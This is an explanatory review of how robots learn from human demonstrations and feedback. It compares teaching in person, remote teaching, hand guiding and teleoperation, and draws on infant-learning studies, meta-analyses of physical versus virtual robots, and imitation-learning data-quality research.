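# How robots learn from people face to face, and how this compares with remote and software-only teaching

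## What is being compared

Robots can acquire skills from people as well as from code that an engineer writes for each task. A person can guide a robot's arm through a motion by hand, steer the robot with a controller, film a chore, or tell the robot afterwards how it did. These are all forms of social learning, which depends on observing or interacting with another agent, unlike solitary trial and error. The teacher may be in the same room as the robot, or the teaching may reach it through a network, a video archive or a simulator. Chatbots also learn from human feedback, though they have no body.

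Whether a robot learns better from someone in the room is harder to ask than it looks, because "face to face" bundles together four things that can come apart:

- whether the learner has a physical body;
- whether the teacher is co-present, meaning in the same physical space at the same time, so that each can see and touch the other;
- which channel carries the teaching: touch, sight, speech or a device such as a joystick;
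- whether the teaching is live or recorded.

The common set-ups fall on these four as follows.

| Set-up | Physical body? | Teacher co-present? | Main channel | Live or recorded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand guiding (kinesthetic teaching) | Yes | Yes | Touch | Live |
| Teleoperation from beside the robot | Yes | Yes | Device | Live |
| Remote operation | Yes | No | Device, with a camera feed | Live, with some delay |
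| Recorded video of people | Yes, once the robot acts | No | Sight, sometimes sound | Recorded |
| Simulated people | Simulated in training, physical afterwards | No | Simulated sight, speech or touch | Neither: software generates the reactions |
| Typed feedback to a chatbot | No | No | Text, through a device | Live, though training often comes later |

The cleanest comparisons are between rows that differ in only one column. Hand guiding and teleoperation from beside the robot differ only in the channel. Moving the same operator and controller to another building ideally changes only co-presence, but in practice a camera feed also replaces direct sight and the network adds delay. Hand guiding and typed feedback to a chatbot differ in all four columns, so any of the four could explain a difference in their results.

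Several of these methods were in use by 2010. That year, *Exploiting Social Partners in Robot Learning*, by Cakmak, DePalma and colleagues, reviewed work in which people moved a robot's arms, teleoperated it or controlled its reward signal directly.

The last column does not show that a teacher can be live while the robot learns only after the session. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) sorts teaching sessions by how often the robot updates what it has learned: never, once after the session, at milestones during it, or continuously. If a person guides the robot by hand and the robot updates once overnight, the teaching is face to face for the teacher, but the training algorithm works from a recording.

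### Policy, demonstration and reward

Suppose someone wants a household robot to put a clean mug in a cupboard. The robot needs a policy, a learned rule that maps what it senses (camera images and joint angles) to what it does next (motor commands). A demonstration is one recorded example of the mug going into the cupboard, stored as a sequence that pairs the observation *o_t* at each moment *t* with the action *a_t* that the teacher produced.

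Imitation learning trains the policy to reproduce those actions. Writing the policy as π, the training algorithm looks for the π that makes the total error

Σ_t loss(π(o_t), a_t)

as small as possible across all the demonstrations, where the loss measures how far the policy's action is from the teacher's. Nothing in the formula mentions mugs or cupboards. The policy can come out well on this measure and still fail in the kitchen, for a reason that Dallas and colleagues describe: with a fixed set of demonstrations, small errors compound and carry the robot into situations that no demonstration covered. The gripper closes slightly off-centre, the mug tilts, and the teacher never showed what to do with a tilted mug. Dataset Aggregation, a method from 2011, addressed this by having the robot ask an expert for the right action while it was carrying out the task.

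Another approach to the same chore uses a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how good it is. It might give +1 for a mug upright on the shelf, −10 for a broken one, and a small penalty for every second that passes. The robot can then search for a policy that collects a high total. Writing the function by hand is difficult because the designer has to think of the breakages in advance. According to *Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), one attraction of social learning is that the robot can acquire a skill without an explicit cost function (a reward function with the sign reversed).

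The robot may instead infer the reward from people. *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition* (2024) describes inverse reinforcement learning, in which the algorithm infers an expert's objective from their behaviour. If three demonstrations follow different routes but all end with the mug on the lower shelf, the teacher probably cares about the shelf and not the route. The inferred goal transfers to a new kitchen better than a copied arm motion would, but it is ambiguous. The teacher may want the mug on the lower shelf, or may have used that shelf because it was nearest, and more demonstrations in the same kitchen won't settle which.

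### Copying the action, the result or the choice of object

Psychologists who study children and animals made a similar distinction before roboticists did. Imitation means reproducing another's actions in order to get the same result. Emulation means copying the result using whatever actions the learner prefers. In stimulus enhancement, the other agent only draws the learner's attention to an object, and the learner works out what to do with it. Cakmak and colleagues add mimicking, which is copying an action without understanding its purpose. After watching someone put the mug away, a robot that imitates might repeat the whole movement to get the mug stored, while one that emulates might get it into the cupboard in its own way. Stimulus enhancement might lead a robot to start experimenting with mugs, and a robot that mimics might make the same arm movement with nothing in its hand.

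Cakmak and colleagues tested how useful each is to a robot by having one robot learn from another. The learner had to discover which actions on which objects made a sound. The simulation had 24 objects, differing in colour, size and shape, and 24 actions (various pokes and grasps), giving 576 combinations. The learner could try 28 of them, about 5%, and a standard classifier trained on the results then predicted the rest. The researchers repeated this 200 times for each environment.

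Stimulus enhancement, emulation, mimicking and imitation were all implemented as changes to a single attention system. Every object feature and action setting had a salience score between 0 and 1, and the learner always applied the most salient action to the most salient object. Under stimulus enhancement, if the partner handled a green object, "green" gained 0.2 and the other colours lost 0.1. Emulation made the same adjustment only if the partner's action had produced a sound, and otherwise scrambled the scores. Mimicking adjusted the scores for actions and left the choice of object to chance, while imitation adjusted the scores for both actions and objects.

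When few objects could make a sound, stimulus enhancement and emulation still found them, but mimicking became less successful. When few actions could make a sound, mimicking still worked and the other two became less successful. A small trial on physical robots, with five runs of eight tries per condition, showed the same pattern. When half the actions but only a quarter of the objects could make a sound, the learner identified 86% of the sound-making combinations with stimulus enhancement and 60% with mimicking. When half the objects but only about 3% of the actions could, it identified 0% with stimulus enhancement and 100% with mimicking.

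Learners that imitated found the sound-making combinations in every environment, but a learner that saw mostly successes predicted sounds where there were none. Imitation also requires a body that can perform the teacher's action. A robot with a two-fingered gripper cannot reproduce a human grip finger by finger, so emulation is often the more realistic aim for a robot learning from video of human hands.

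The partner's behaviour mattered as much as the learner's strategy. When the partner mostly pursued some other goal, blind copying led the learner to the wrong objects and actions, and copying only after hearing a sound worked better. When the partner behaved more like a deliberate teacher, showing the right object or the right action without completing the task, blind copying did better, because a learner that waited for the sound ignored most of what the partner showed.

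However, this work did not test the effect of presence. The partner followed preset behaviour and sent its data straight to the learner, so the learner could have learned just as much from a log file of the partner's actions. Cakmak and colleagues left the study of human trainers to future work.

### The infant study

Much of the intuition that presence should matter comes from research on children, especially one experiment. Between 6 and 12 months, infants lose much of their ability to tell apart speech sounds that their own language does not use. *Foreign-language experience in infancy* (Kuhl, Tsao and Liu, 2003) tested whether a little foreign speech could reverse the loss. Nine-month-old American infants came to a laboratory for twelve 25-minute sessions over four weeks. Native Mandarin speakers sat about three feet away, read to them from children's books and played with toys. A control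 group had the same sessions in English.

Afterwards the researchers tested whether the infants turned their heads when one Mandarin consonant changed to a similar one. The Mandarin group scored 65.7% and the English group 56.7%; guessing would score 50%. The Mandarin group's score was statistically indistinguishable from that of infants raised in Taiwan.

Kuhl and colleagues then showed new infants the same speakers and materials on a professionally made DVD, or played them only the soundtrack. Neither group did better than the English controls, although these infants heard more Mandarin than the live group (about 50,000 syllables on average, compared with 33,000). The groups were small, with 10 and 11 infants completing the live conditions and 15 and 13 completing the recorded ones. Observers rated the infants' attention at 3.53 out of 5 for live Mandarin, 2.79 for the DVD and 1.48 for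 sound alone. Kuhl and colleagues suggest that a live person's social cues hold an infant's attention and motivate learning, and that the speaker's gaze shows which toy or picture the words are about.

There are several reasons not to apply this result to robots. The DVD removed both co-presence and live interaction, so the experiment cannot show which of them the infants needed. Later studies of toddlers tested the two separately and disagreed. *Skype me! Socially Contingent Interactions Help Toddlers Learn Language* (Roseberry, Hirsh-Pasek and Golinkoff, 2013) reports that 36 toddlers were taught new verbs, and that they learned from a person in the room and from a responsive person on video chat, but not from a recording. On this evidence, toddlers' learning depends on the teacher's responsiveness rather than physical presence.

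In *Let's Chat*, Troseth, Strouse and colleagues (2018) tested 176 toddlers, aged 24 or 30 months, with a speaker who was either in the room or on a screen, and who either responded to the child or followed a script. Neither age group reliably learned the new word from a screen, even when the speaker was responsive. The 30-month-olds learned from a speaker in the room even when she ignored their reactions. The 24-month-olds scored above chance only with the responsive speaker in the room, but the differences between conditions were not statistically reliable. Troseth and colleagues point out that their video groups had to transfer a word from a flat picture to a solid object, whereas the children in the verb study were tested on a screen and had already played interactive games over the video link.

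Infants can also learn some things from recordings. *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception* cites experiments in which infants regained sensitivity to faces of other races by watching videos and to foreign musical rhythms by listening to a CD.

The larger difficulty is that the proposed mechanism is the infant's own arousal. In a follow-up that Kuhl co-authored, nine-month-olds used a touchscreen to play language videos, some alone and some beside another baby. UConn Today's *Infants Are More Likely to Learn When With a Peer* (2018) reports that the paired infants showed more mature brain responses to the sounds, with no difference in exposure time. The other baby did not teach them anything; Kuhl's explanation was that company makes infants more alert, and that alert infants learn more.

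A training algorithm processes every frame it receives, and a camera pointed at a person can yield the same pixels as a good recording of that person. Kuhl and colleagues kept the teaching as similar as they could across conditions, so that any difference would show up in the learner. With robots, the difference is more likely to arise in the teacher, who may behave differently when the robot is in the room.

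### The chain the evidence has to support

A person's presence can help a robot learn only by changing how the person teaches, which changes the data and, in turn, the policy. The teaching channel can also affect the data by itself, since a hand on the robot's arm supplies force readings that a video lacks. This is one reason to keep channel and presence separate. Each step needs its own kind of evidence. How people behave towards a robot in the room is evidence about the first step, and how varied or accurate their demonstrations are is evidence about the second. Only the robot's performance on the task can show whether the policy improved.

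Teachers can change their behavior a great deal even when the robot learns nothing. Dallas and colleagues applied their scale to 20 published studies. In some of them, the robot followed a script, so the teaching had no effect on what it did later. Its gaze and apparent responsiveness still led people to exaggerate their movements and adjust their timing.

The later links have firmer support, at least on a small scale. When Cakmak and colleagues changed only the partner's behaviour, the learner's results also changed.

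Even if every link in the chain held, teaching in person might not be worthwhile, because teaching at a distance may supply far more data, and more data can make up for lower quality. In the sound-making task, it sometimes did. When at least half of the objects made a sound, a robot exploring alone reached 90 to 100% once it had twice as many tries. When only 4% of objects and 4% of actions produced a sound, even 116 tries were often too few for the robot to succeed even once, and guidance from a partner helped more than extra practice.

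## How people behave towards a robot in the room and on a screen

For about twenty years, researchers in human-robot interaction have tested whether people act differently when a robot is in the room with them rather than on a screen, partly because experiments with on-screen robots cost much less to run. In a typical experiment, one group talks to a physical robot, plays a game with it or takes its advice. Another group does the same with a video feed or an animated version of the robot.

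Researchers in the field usually expect the embodiment hypothesis to hold, which is that a physical body makes people more engaged with a robot and the interaction more enjoyable. This wording does not distinguish between having a body and being present.

### Separating presence from the body

In *The benefit of being physically present*, Li (2015) surveyed 33 experiments that used three arrangements: a robot in the same room, a physical robot shown on a screen, and an animated character on a screen. Comparing the robot in the room with the robot on video changes whether the robot is present but not its body. The robot on video and the animated character both appear on a screen, so comparing them changes only whether the image shows a physical machine.

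Robots in the room were more persuasive and made a better impression than robots on a screen, whether filmed or animated. People also performed better with a robot in the room than with one on video. They responded no differently to a filmed robot than to an animated character. Li concluded that people respond to a robot's presence in the room rather than to its physical body. If that is right, an operator who watches a real robot through a camera may treat it much like a simulated one.

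*Does the Goal Matter?* (2021) compared a physical robot, a video recording of a robot and a virtual agent. As Li would predict, the virtual agent and the recorded robot did not differ reliably in how likable or humanlike people found them. Participants also rated how strongly they felt that each one was there with them, and the average ratings were 3.95 for the physical robot, 3.87 for the virtual agent and 3.59 for the recorded robot. The virtual agent felt almost as present as the physical robot, yet people liked it less, so a feeling of presence cannot fully explain why people prefer a robot in the room.

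Li's survey also gives little sense of how large the advantage is, because Li judged the direction of each result without pooling the sizes. The crucial comparison, between a robot in the room and a video recording of one, rests on few experiments. Mara, Stein and colleagues (2021), in *User Responses to a Humanoid Robot*, found only four studies in the survey that made it with a humanoid robot. A larger review, *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots* (Deng, Mutlu and Matarić, 2019), covered 65 experiments, but by Mara and colleagues' count only six publications in it compared a live robot with video of the same robot. The results were inconclusive, and in two cases the virtual version did better than the physical one.

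Mara and colleagues then ran a more tightly controlled comparison. An actor and Roboy, a child-sized humanoid robot, performed a scripted conversation of about four and a half minutes while a hidden technician operated the robot. Some participants watched live. Others watched a recording, filmed from a live observer's position, on an ordinary screen, on a 3D screen or through a virtual-reality headset. The viewing format changed how immediate the scene felt, but had no detectable effect on how likable or eerie participants found the robot, or on whether they would buy one.

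The experiment had 120 participants across four conditions, enough to reliably detect only a medium-to-large effect. Participants also only watched, whereas a person teaching a robot has to interact with it directly.

### What the pooled numbers show

*Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?* (Esterwood, Guan and colleagues, 2025) estimates the size of the difference with a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many experiments. It includes only studies that compared a physical robot with a non-physical version of a similar robot on the same outcome. It excludes studies of telepresence robots, so its results apply more to depictions of robots than to real robots that people reach over a network.

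They analysed three outcomes. Anthropomorphism is the tendency to attribute human qualities to the robot, social presence is the sense of dealing with a real social partner, and engagement is the wish to keep up the connection during a task. For each outcome they calculated an average correlation, *r*, between the type of robot and people's responses, correcting for imprecise measures and sample size. An *r* of 0 means no difference in responses to physical and non-physical robots.

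| Outcome | Studies | People | Average *r* | 95% confidence interval | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism | 11 | 642 | −0.015 | −0.18 to 0.15 | 64% |
| Social presence | 9 | 376 | −0.12 | −0.41 to 0.16 | 79% |
| Social presence, screen only | 7 | 302 | −0.25 | −0.57 to 0.04 | 77% |
| Social presence, virtual reality only | 4 | 259 | −0.001 | −0.45 to 0.45 | 74% |
| Engagement | 9 | 402 | −0.19 | −0.41 to 0.04 | 75% |
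| Engagement, observed behaviour | 5 | 318 | −0.17 | −0.61 to 0.26 | 88% |
| Engagement, self-reports | 5 | 146 | −0.08 | −0.39 to 0.22 | 22% |

Esterwood and colleagues do not state in the main text what a minus sign means, but they label the rows by the non-physical robot, so a negative number most likely means that people responded less strongly to the robot on a screen or in virtual reality. If so, all the averages favour the physical robot, but every interval includes zero. They conclude that non-physical robots are viable alternatives for research, but the evidence is too imprecise to support that conclusion for social presence and engagement.

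For engagement, the interval runs from *r* = −0.41 to 0.04. If the two groups are equal in size, −0.41 corresponds to a gap of about 0.9 standard deviations, so the average person facing the non-physical robot would be less engaged than roughly 80% of the people facing the physical one. A value of 0.04 would be a negligible advantage for the non-physical robot. The data are therefore compatible with a large benefit from presence and with no benefit at all.

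Individual experiments can also have too few participants to detect a difference. *Gaze Cueing and the Role of Presence in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) reports that people rated a robot in the room at 15.19 for animacy (how alive it seemed) and a virtual agent at 13.95. The gap, about 0.3 standard deviations, was not statistically significant. Detecting a true gap of that size four times out of five would take about 175 people in each group. The studies of social presence that Esterwood and colleagues collected had 50 participants on average.

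### Why this does not show equivalence

A non-significant result means the data do not rule out a difference of zero. To show that two conditions are equivalent, researchers have to rule out every difference large enough to matter. They choose a margin, then check whether the whole confidence interval for the difference falls inside it.

A test for a difference and a test for equivalence can give results that seem to conflict. In *Exploring Immersive Social-Physical Interaction with Virtual Characters through Coordinated Robotic Encountered-Type Contact* (2025), researchers used a robot to add physical touch to encounters with virtual characters. Touch had no significant overall effect on people's comfort (p = 0.114). The researchers then ran an equivalence test, treating differences of up to half a point on a seven-point scale as unimportant. The estimated difference between the version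 without touch and one of the versions with it was −0.33, with a 90% interval from −0.58 to −0.09. Because the interval extended past −0.5, they could not conclude that the two versions were equivalent.

Esterwood and colleagues set no such margin in their main analysis. If a correlation smaller than 0.2 in either direction (a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations) is too small to matter, the interval for anthropomorphism, −0.18 to 0.15, falls within that limit. The intervals for social presence and engagement extend well beyond it. With a stricter limit of 0.1, all three intervals extend beyond the limit.

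The preprint *Physically Present or Virtually Represented* gives a more precise estimate for a related outcome, whether people accept a robot. It pools 30 studies with 1,944 participants and defines acceptance broadly, to include attitudes, enjoyment, trust and intention to use the robot. The overall estimate, from 25 of the studies, is 0.07, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.16. The abstract labels this number r², but a squared value cannot be negative, so it is probably an average *r*. The whole interval is within 0.2 of zero, so acceptance would pass at that margin. For both acceptance and anthropomorphism, the average difference between physical and non-physical robots is probably modest at most.

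### Averages that hide disagreement

The I² column estimates how much of the variation between studies reflects real differences and not chance. It comes from a statistic called Q, which measures how far the individual results lie from their average:

I² = (Q − df) / Q

Here df is the number of studies minus one. For anthropomorphism, Q is 28.1 and df is 10, which gives 64%. The paper lists Q as 3.87 for social presence and 3.2 for engagement. Neither value gives the percentage in the table, but 38.7 and 32 would, so the decimal point is probably misplaced in both.

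The differences between studies are large compared with the averages. For engagement, the correlations average −0.19, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Even after allowing for chance, presence probably helped a good deal in some experiments and very little, or not at all, in others. The average is therefore a poor guide to any one situation, such as a person teaching a robot to load a dishwasher.

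Esterwood and colleagues examined whether the type of display could explain the results. For social presence, the average was −0.25 for robots on a screen and almost exactly zero for robots in virtual reality. They judged that the display was unlikely to matter, but the virtual-reality estimate comes from only four studies and its interval runs from −0.45 to 0.45. A headset could therefore preserve much of the social presence lost on a flat screen without the difference being detectable in these data. This matters for remote teaching, where an operator may use either display.

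They also removed outliers, which calls for some caution. The procedure repeats the meta-analysis with one study left out each time and flags any study whose result falls outside the range that the others suggest. For social presence, it removed three of the 12 studies. One was a 2008 experiment by Kiesler and colleagues, in which people discussed their health with a robot in the room, the same robot projected onto a screen, or a software agent shown nearby or farther away. According to a summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, people clearly treated the physical robot most like a human, but they shared less medical information with it.

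Removing a study for its extreme result makes sense if something went wrong in the study, but extreme results may be the most informative for finding out where presence matters. Esterwood and colleagues report that putting the outliers back did not significantly change their findings, so removing them did not create the null result, though it may have made the literature look more consistent than it is.

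### What people report and what they do

People may treat two robots differently even when they give them the same score on a questionnaire, and a robot can learn only from how people treat it. Deng, Mutlu and Matarić reviewed a 2012 experiment by Segura and colleagues in which people could choose between a physical robot companion and a virtual version of it. They chose the physical robot more often and found it less annoying, but their ratings of the two did not reflect this preference.

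A 2023 meta-analysis by Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch found the same split more widely. According to Esterwood and colleagues' summary, physical robots did better on objective measures, such as observable behaviour, but not on subjective ones. Esterwood and colleagues' own analysis of engagement did not reproduce this, but that is weak evidence against it. They had only five studies with objective measures, and the interval from −0.61 to 0.26 includes a considerable advantage for the physical robot.

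Learning is another outcome that does not depend on what people think of the robot. In a 2012 experiment by Leyzberg, Spaulding and colleagues, people solved puzzles while a robot tutor occasionally gave advice. According to *Why do we even need robots?*, a blog post by Furhat Robotics, which sells social robots, the experiment had five conditions: no advice, random advice from the robot, and personalised advice from a voice, a robot on video or a robot in the room. The last two conditions both used personalised advice, so comparing them isolates the effect of the robot's physical presence. The paper's title, *The Physical Presence of a Robot Tutor Increases Cognitive Learning Gains*, states the result.

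The person, not the robot, is the learner in this experiment. It is still evidence that a robot's presence can change what people do with the same information, but it cannot show whether people would explain a task better to a robot beside them.

### The missing measure

*A Meta-Analysis on Remote HRI and In-Person HRI* (Liang and Nejat, 2022) reviews 14 studies that compare robots assisting people in person and remotely. The outcomes fall into three classes: enjoyment; attitudes, such as liking and trust; and efficacy, which includes how well people perform a task, how hard they find it, and whether they comply with the robot.

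The studies they reviewed had about 8,400 participants in total, but 7,685 of those came from a single experiment in a public space, and the smallest study had nine. Liang and Nejat also rated publication bias as serious for every class of outcome. If researchers are more likely to publish an experiment when the physical robot does better, the published record will exaggerate the benefit of physical presence. Esterwood and colleagues found little sign of this bias in their own data, although the usual test can easily miss it with only 9 to 11 studies.

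For robot learning, the larger gap is that none of these outcomes measures how well people teach. In the assistive studies, the robot coached or prompted people, or asked and answered questions. Nobody had to show it how to do something, notice that it had misunderstood, and try again. An engaged teacher might work for longer and give more demonstrations, but those demonstrations could all be the same. Anthropomorphism could even make the teaching worse if a teacher assumes that a humanlike robot understands what a person would, and so leaves out steps.

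In a direct test, people would teach one robot the same task with the same controller, some from beside it and some over a camera link. Researchers could count how many different starting positions each teacher covered and how often the teacher showed the robot how to recover from a mistake. They could then train a separate policy on each group's demonstrations and see which did the task better.

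## Guiding a robot by hand compared with steering it through a device

Most experiments that train robots on people's demonstrations vary how the teacher controls the robot rather than where the teacher is. Some teachers move the robot's arm by hand and others steer it with a device, usually from nearby. The results are therefore much more informative about the method of control than about the effect of the teacher's physical presence.

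### How each method produces training data

According to *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot training data, kinesthetic teaching is the most direct form of human control, and it particularly suits arms on a fixed base and tasks that need accurate positioning. Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025), in *How to Train Your Robots?*, used the following procedure:

1. The arm goes limp. Its motors cancel out its weight but do not pull it towards any position, so a person can move it freely.
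2. The person moves the arm through the task. At each moment the computer records the gripper's pose (its position and orientation) and whether it is open or closed.
3. Someone puts the objects back where they started.
4. The robot repeats the motion on its own, using the recorded poses as targets. The computer now records the commands and the camera images.

The replay is there for two reasons. Imitation learning needs to know which command goes with each observation, and a limp arm receives no movement commands. Images from the original demonstration would also show the person's hands, which will be missing when the robot works alone. During the replay, the command at time *t* is the gap between the recorded pose and the gripper's current pose:

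a_t = p_t(recorded) − p_t(current)

If the recorded position is 112 mm along the table and the gripper is at 100 mm, the command is to move 12 mm forward.

Some systems avoid the replay. In *ALOHA Lightning*, Yao, Wu and colleagues (2026) blacked out the parts of the image around the person's hands, and the same areas when the robot worked alone. Their policy learned to predict the next recorded joint positions, which were then used as commands. It inserted a battery into a remote control in 85% of trials, compared with 75% for a policy trained on unedited images.

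In teleoperation, the device supplies the robot's commands, so they don't have to be recovered. Li and colleagues tested two devices, a virtual-reality (VR) controller and a spacemouse. With the VR controller, the gripper copies the person's hand movements while they hold down a button. Releasing the button stops the robot so the person can return their hand to a comfortable position, which they have to do repeatedly during large rotations. The spacemouse is a desktop controller that sets the gripper's direction and speed. With either device, people cannot feel the arm reach a joint limit or press against an object, although they can when they guide it by hand.

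### One teacher, three methods

Li and colleagues compared the policies each method produced. They used a seven-jointed arm and three tasks: opening a drawer, turning a glass upside down and moving it, and pressing the pump on a bottle of hand sanitizer. One person, who had used none of the methods before and practised each one equally, gave all 900 demonstrations, 100 per method for each task. They switched methods after every 10 demonstrations and marked where the objects started to keep conditions similar.

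The researchers then trained a separate diffusion policy on each set of 100 demonstrations. A diffusion policy starts with random numbers and refines them step by step into a sequence of movements. Each policy used two camera views and the arm's position to predict 16 actions at a time, carried out the first eight, and then predicted again. The researchers tested each policy in 20 trials, half of them in situations unlike those in the demonstrations.

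Hand guiding produced the best policies for the glass and, by a large margin, for the drawer. It did worse than teleoperation for the sanitizer, which requires a firm push.

With 20 trials, small differences in success rate could be due to chance. A policy that succeeds 14 times out of 20 could have a true success rate anywhere between about 46% and 88%. Using a single demonstrator keeps differences in skill and style out of the comparison, but the ranking might not hold for other teachers.

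### Why a replayed motion loses force

The sanitizer result has a mechanical explanation. Someone who guides a gripper onto a table can press lightly or hard, and the recorded position will be the same. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *DexForce*, describe what happens when a robot replays such a recording. Its controller behaves like a spring between the gripper and the target. Leaving out a term that damps fast movements, the force is

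F = k × (target position − current position)

where *k* is the stiffness. Suppose that *k* is 300 newtons per metre and the person pressed on the table with a force of 3 newtons. The recorded position is the table's surface. When the gripper arrives there, the gap is zero and so is the force. To press with 3 newtons, the robot would need a target 10 mm below the surface.

A sanitizer pump gives way when someone presses it, so the recorded path goes down. On replay, however, the controller pushes less as the gripper nears the recorded depth, and the pump's resistance can stop it short. Li and colleagues replayed the motion a second time, with a correction based on how far the gripper had fallen short. The second replay operated the pump, but its commands were jerky, and the policy learned from those commands.

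Chen and colleagues measured the force instead, with sensors at the base of a robot hand's fingertips, and shifted each target accordingly:

target = recorded position + c × measured force

They chose the constant *c* by hand, and one value worked for all six tasks, including unscrewing a nut and opening an AirPods case. Policies trained on the shifted targets succeeded in 76% of trials on average. Policies trained on the recorded positions almost never succeeded, and usually moved the fingers to the object without applying any force. The weakness that Li and colleagues found therefore comes from recording only positions, since they had no force sensor.

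The force sensors also helped while the robot was working. It opened the AirPods case in 17 of 30 trials when it used camera images and force readings, but in only one when it used images alone. Giving the policy only a signal of whether each finger was touching something worked less well than giving it the measured force. *From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) uses force readings to divide a hand-guided demonstration into stages, counting segments with an average force below 2 newtons as free movement and the rest as contact.

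Even a recording of both motion and force does not specify how stiff the robot should be, as *Residual Compliant Policy* (2026) points out. A push of 3 newtons could come from a stiffness of 300 newtons per metre and a target 10 mm away, or from a stiffness of 3,000 and a target 1 mm away. If the table is 5 mm higher than expected, the soft controller presses with an extra 1.5 newtons and the stiff one with an extra 15. The right stiffness has to come from another source, such as how much the motion varies between demonstrations.

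### Consistent commands and varied situations

Li and colleagues also looked for properties of the data that might explain why some policies did better. One was action variance, which is high when the teacher gives different commands in similar situations:

ActionVariance(D) = (1/|D|) Σ (a − ā(s))²

The sum runs over every recorded pair of a state *s* and an action *a* in the dataset *D*, which contains |*D*| pairs. The term ā(s) is the average action in the *K* recorded states most similar to *s*. Li and colleagues set *K* to 200 for their main demonstrator. They judged similarity by the arm's position and ignored the camera images.

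Suppose four demonstrations pass through the same state, and the teacher commands the robot to move forward by 9, 10, 10 and 11 mm there. The average is 10 and the squared differences from it are 1, 0, 0 and 1, so the variance, which is the average of the squared differences, is 0.5. If the commands are 4, 10, 10 and 16 mm, the average is still 10, but the squared differences are 36, 0, 0 and 36, and the variance is 18.

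If the scatter is random, an estimate of the right command from four examples will typically be off by about 0.4 mm in the consistent case and 2.4 mm in the inconsistent one. More demonstrations would shrink both errors, but a robot may pass through a given state only a few times in the dataset.

Small errors matter because they compound. Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, derived a limit on how far the states that a policy reaches can drift from those that the teacher visits:

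drift ≤ (1/H) Σ (H − t) × d_t, summed from t = 0 to H − 1

Here *H* is the number of steps in the task, and *d_t* is the average mismatch between the policy's actions and the teacher's at step *t*. Drift and mismatch are both Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how much two probability distributions differ. In a task of 100 steps, a mismatch at the first step counts 100 times as much as the same mismatch at the last, because it can cause further errors throughout the task.

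The formula measures the mismatch in the states that the policy itself reaches. Consistent commands keep this mismatch low in states where the policy has examples to learn from. Training does not limit the mismatch in states without examples, so it also helps if the demonstrations cover a wide range of states. For example, if the demonstrations include someone straightening a tilted mug, the robot can use what it learned from them when it tilts a mug itself.

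However, more varied demonstrations can also be less consistent. In simulations with a scripted teacher, Belkhale and colleagues randomly disturbed the movement that followed each command in some datasets, and the commands themselves in others. They matched the disturbances so that both kinds of dataset covered a similar range of states. When demonstrations were scarce, disturbing the commands produced much worse policies. After a disturbed movement, the teacher still gives a good command from the new state, but a disturbed command is itself a bad example. Even disturbed movements stopped helping once they spread a small dataset over too many states.

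Action variance also misses some bad data. Belkhale and colleagues examined two sets of 100 human demonstrations of putting a square nut on a peg. The variance was 0.062 in one set and 0.061 in the other, but policies trained on them succeeded 36% and 2% of the time, respectively. In the worse set, people had grasped different parts of the nut instead of its handle. The researchers suspect that a measure calculated one moment at a time cannot detect such differences in strategy.

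In the study by Li and colleagues, hand-guided demonstrations had lower action variance than teleoperated ones for the drawer and the glass, and teleoperation generally covered more varied states. For the sanitizer, hand guiding had high variance. The same person gave all the demonstrations, so the likely cause is the corrected replay. If so, action variance depends on how the computer reconstructs the commands as well as how consistent the teacher is.

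Because the two methods had different strengths, Li and colleagues combined a small number of hand-guided demonstrations with a larger number from the VR controller. They left out the sanitizer because its hand-guided data were poor. The best policies trained on mixed data outperformed those trained on a single method by 20% on average. For the glass, 100 mixed demonstrations gave a success rate of 75%, compared with 70% for 100 hand-guided ones. This difference is only one trial in 20, so a better reason to mix methods for this task is that it spares the teacher much of the physical work and does not seem to make the policy worse.

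### Speed, effort and what teachers prefer

Li and colleagues also asked 12 university students, six of whom considered themselves experts in training robots, to try all three methods. The students needed less practice to feel confident with hand guiding. They found it less mentally demanding and less frustrating than teleoperation, but more physically tiring. Most preferred it for getting a robot to complete a particular task, but most chose teleoperation for collecting a large dataset. Researchers have also used teleoperation to gather most of the existing large datasets.

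Later studies found the same trade-off. In *DexDirect*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten people use a robot arm with a multi-fingered hand. In one condition, they pulled the arm by a handle while a webcam tracked their other hand to control the robot's fingers. In two others, the arm followed their movements through a phone or a depth camera. Each person had 11 minutes per method, spread over five tasks such as unplugging a USB connector and erasing a whiteboard. The group produced 481 successful demonstrations with the handle, 151 with the phone and 28 with the camera. The handle scored lowest for mental demand and highest for physical demand.

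Kim and colleagues did not train policies on the three sets of demonstrations, so their study shows how quickly people can produce usable data but not which data teach a robot best. Vanc, Behrens and colleagues also did not train a policy in *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026). Eight people gave 168 demonstrations by hand guiding, with a gamepad or with sensor-tracked hand gestures, and the robot then replayed each one, usually at least three times. The table gives the share of replays that succeeded and the average length of a demonstration.

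| Method | Putting a peg in a bowl | Touching a point with a probe | Wrapping a cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand guiding | 88%, 17 s | 83%, 20 s | 58%, 24 s |
| Gamepad | 99%, 26 s | 80%, 39 s | 53%, 65 s |
| Hand gestures | 93%, 38 s | 72%, 42 s | 49%, 75 s |

The gamepad did best on the peg, which people could pick up from above with little rotation. The other tasks required turning the gripper while positioning it, which took separate commands on the gamepad. On these tasks, the gaps in success between hand guiding and the gamepad are small for a study with eight participants, but the difference in speed is much clearer. Even if each hand-guided cable demonstration had to be replayed at the same pace, the two would take about 48 seconds, plus the time to reset the cable, compared with 65 seconds for the gamepad.

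Hand guiding can also make the trained robot faster. Yao and colleagues compared it with leader-follower control, in which the operator moves one pair of arms and the robot's arms copy them. Policies trained on hand-guided demonstrations inserted the battery in 85% of trials and took about 6 seconds, compared with 55% and about 18 seconds for policies trained on leader-follower demonstrations. Running the slower policy at twice the control frequency reduced its success rate to 15%. The robot also learned from hand guiding to toss a ball from one arm to the other, and caught it half the time. The researchers could not demonstrate this task with the leader arms.

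### Recording poses instead of the whole motion

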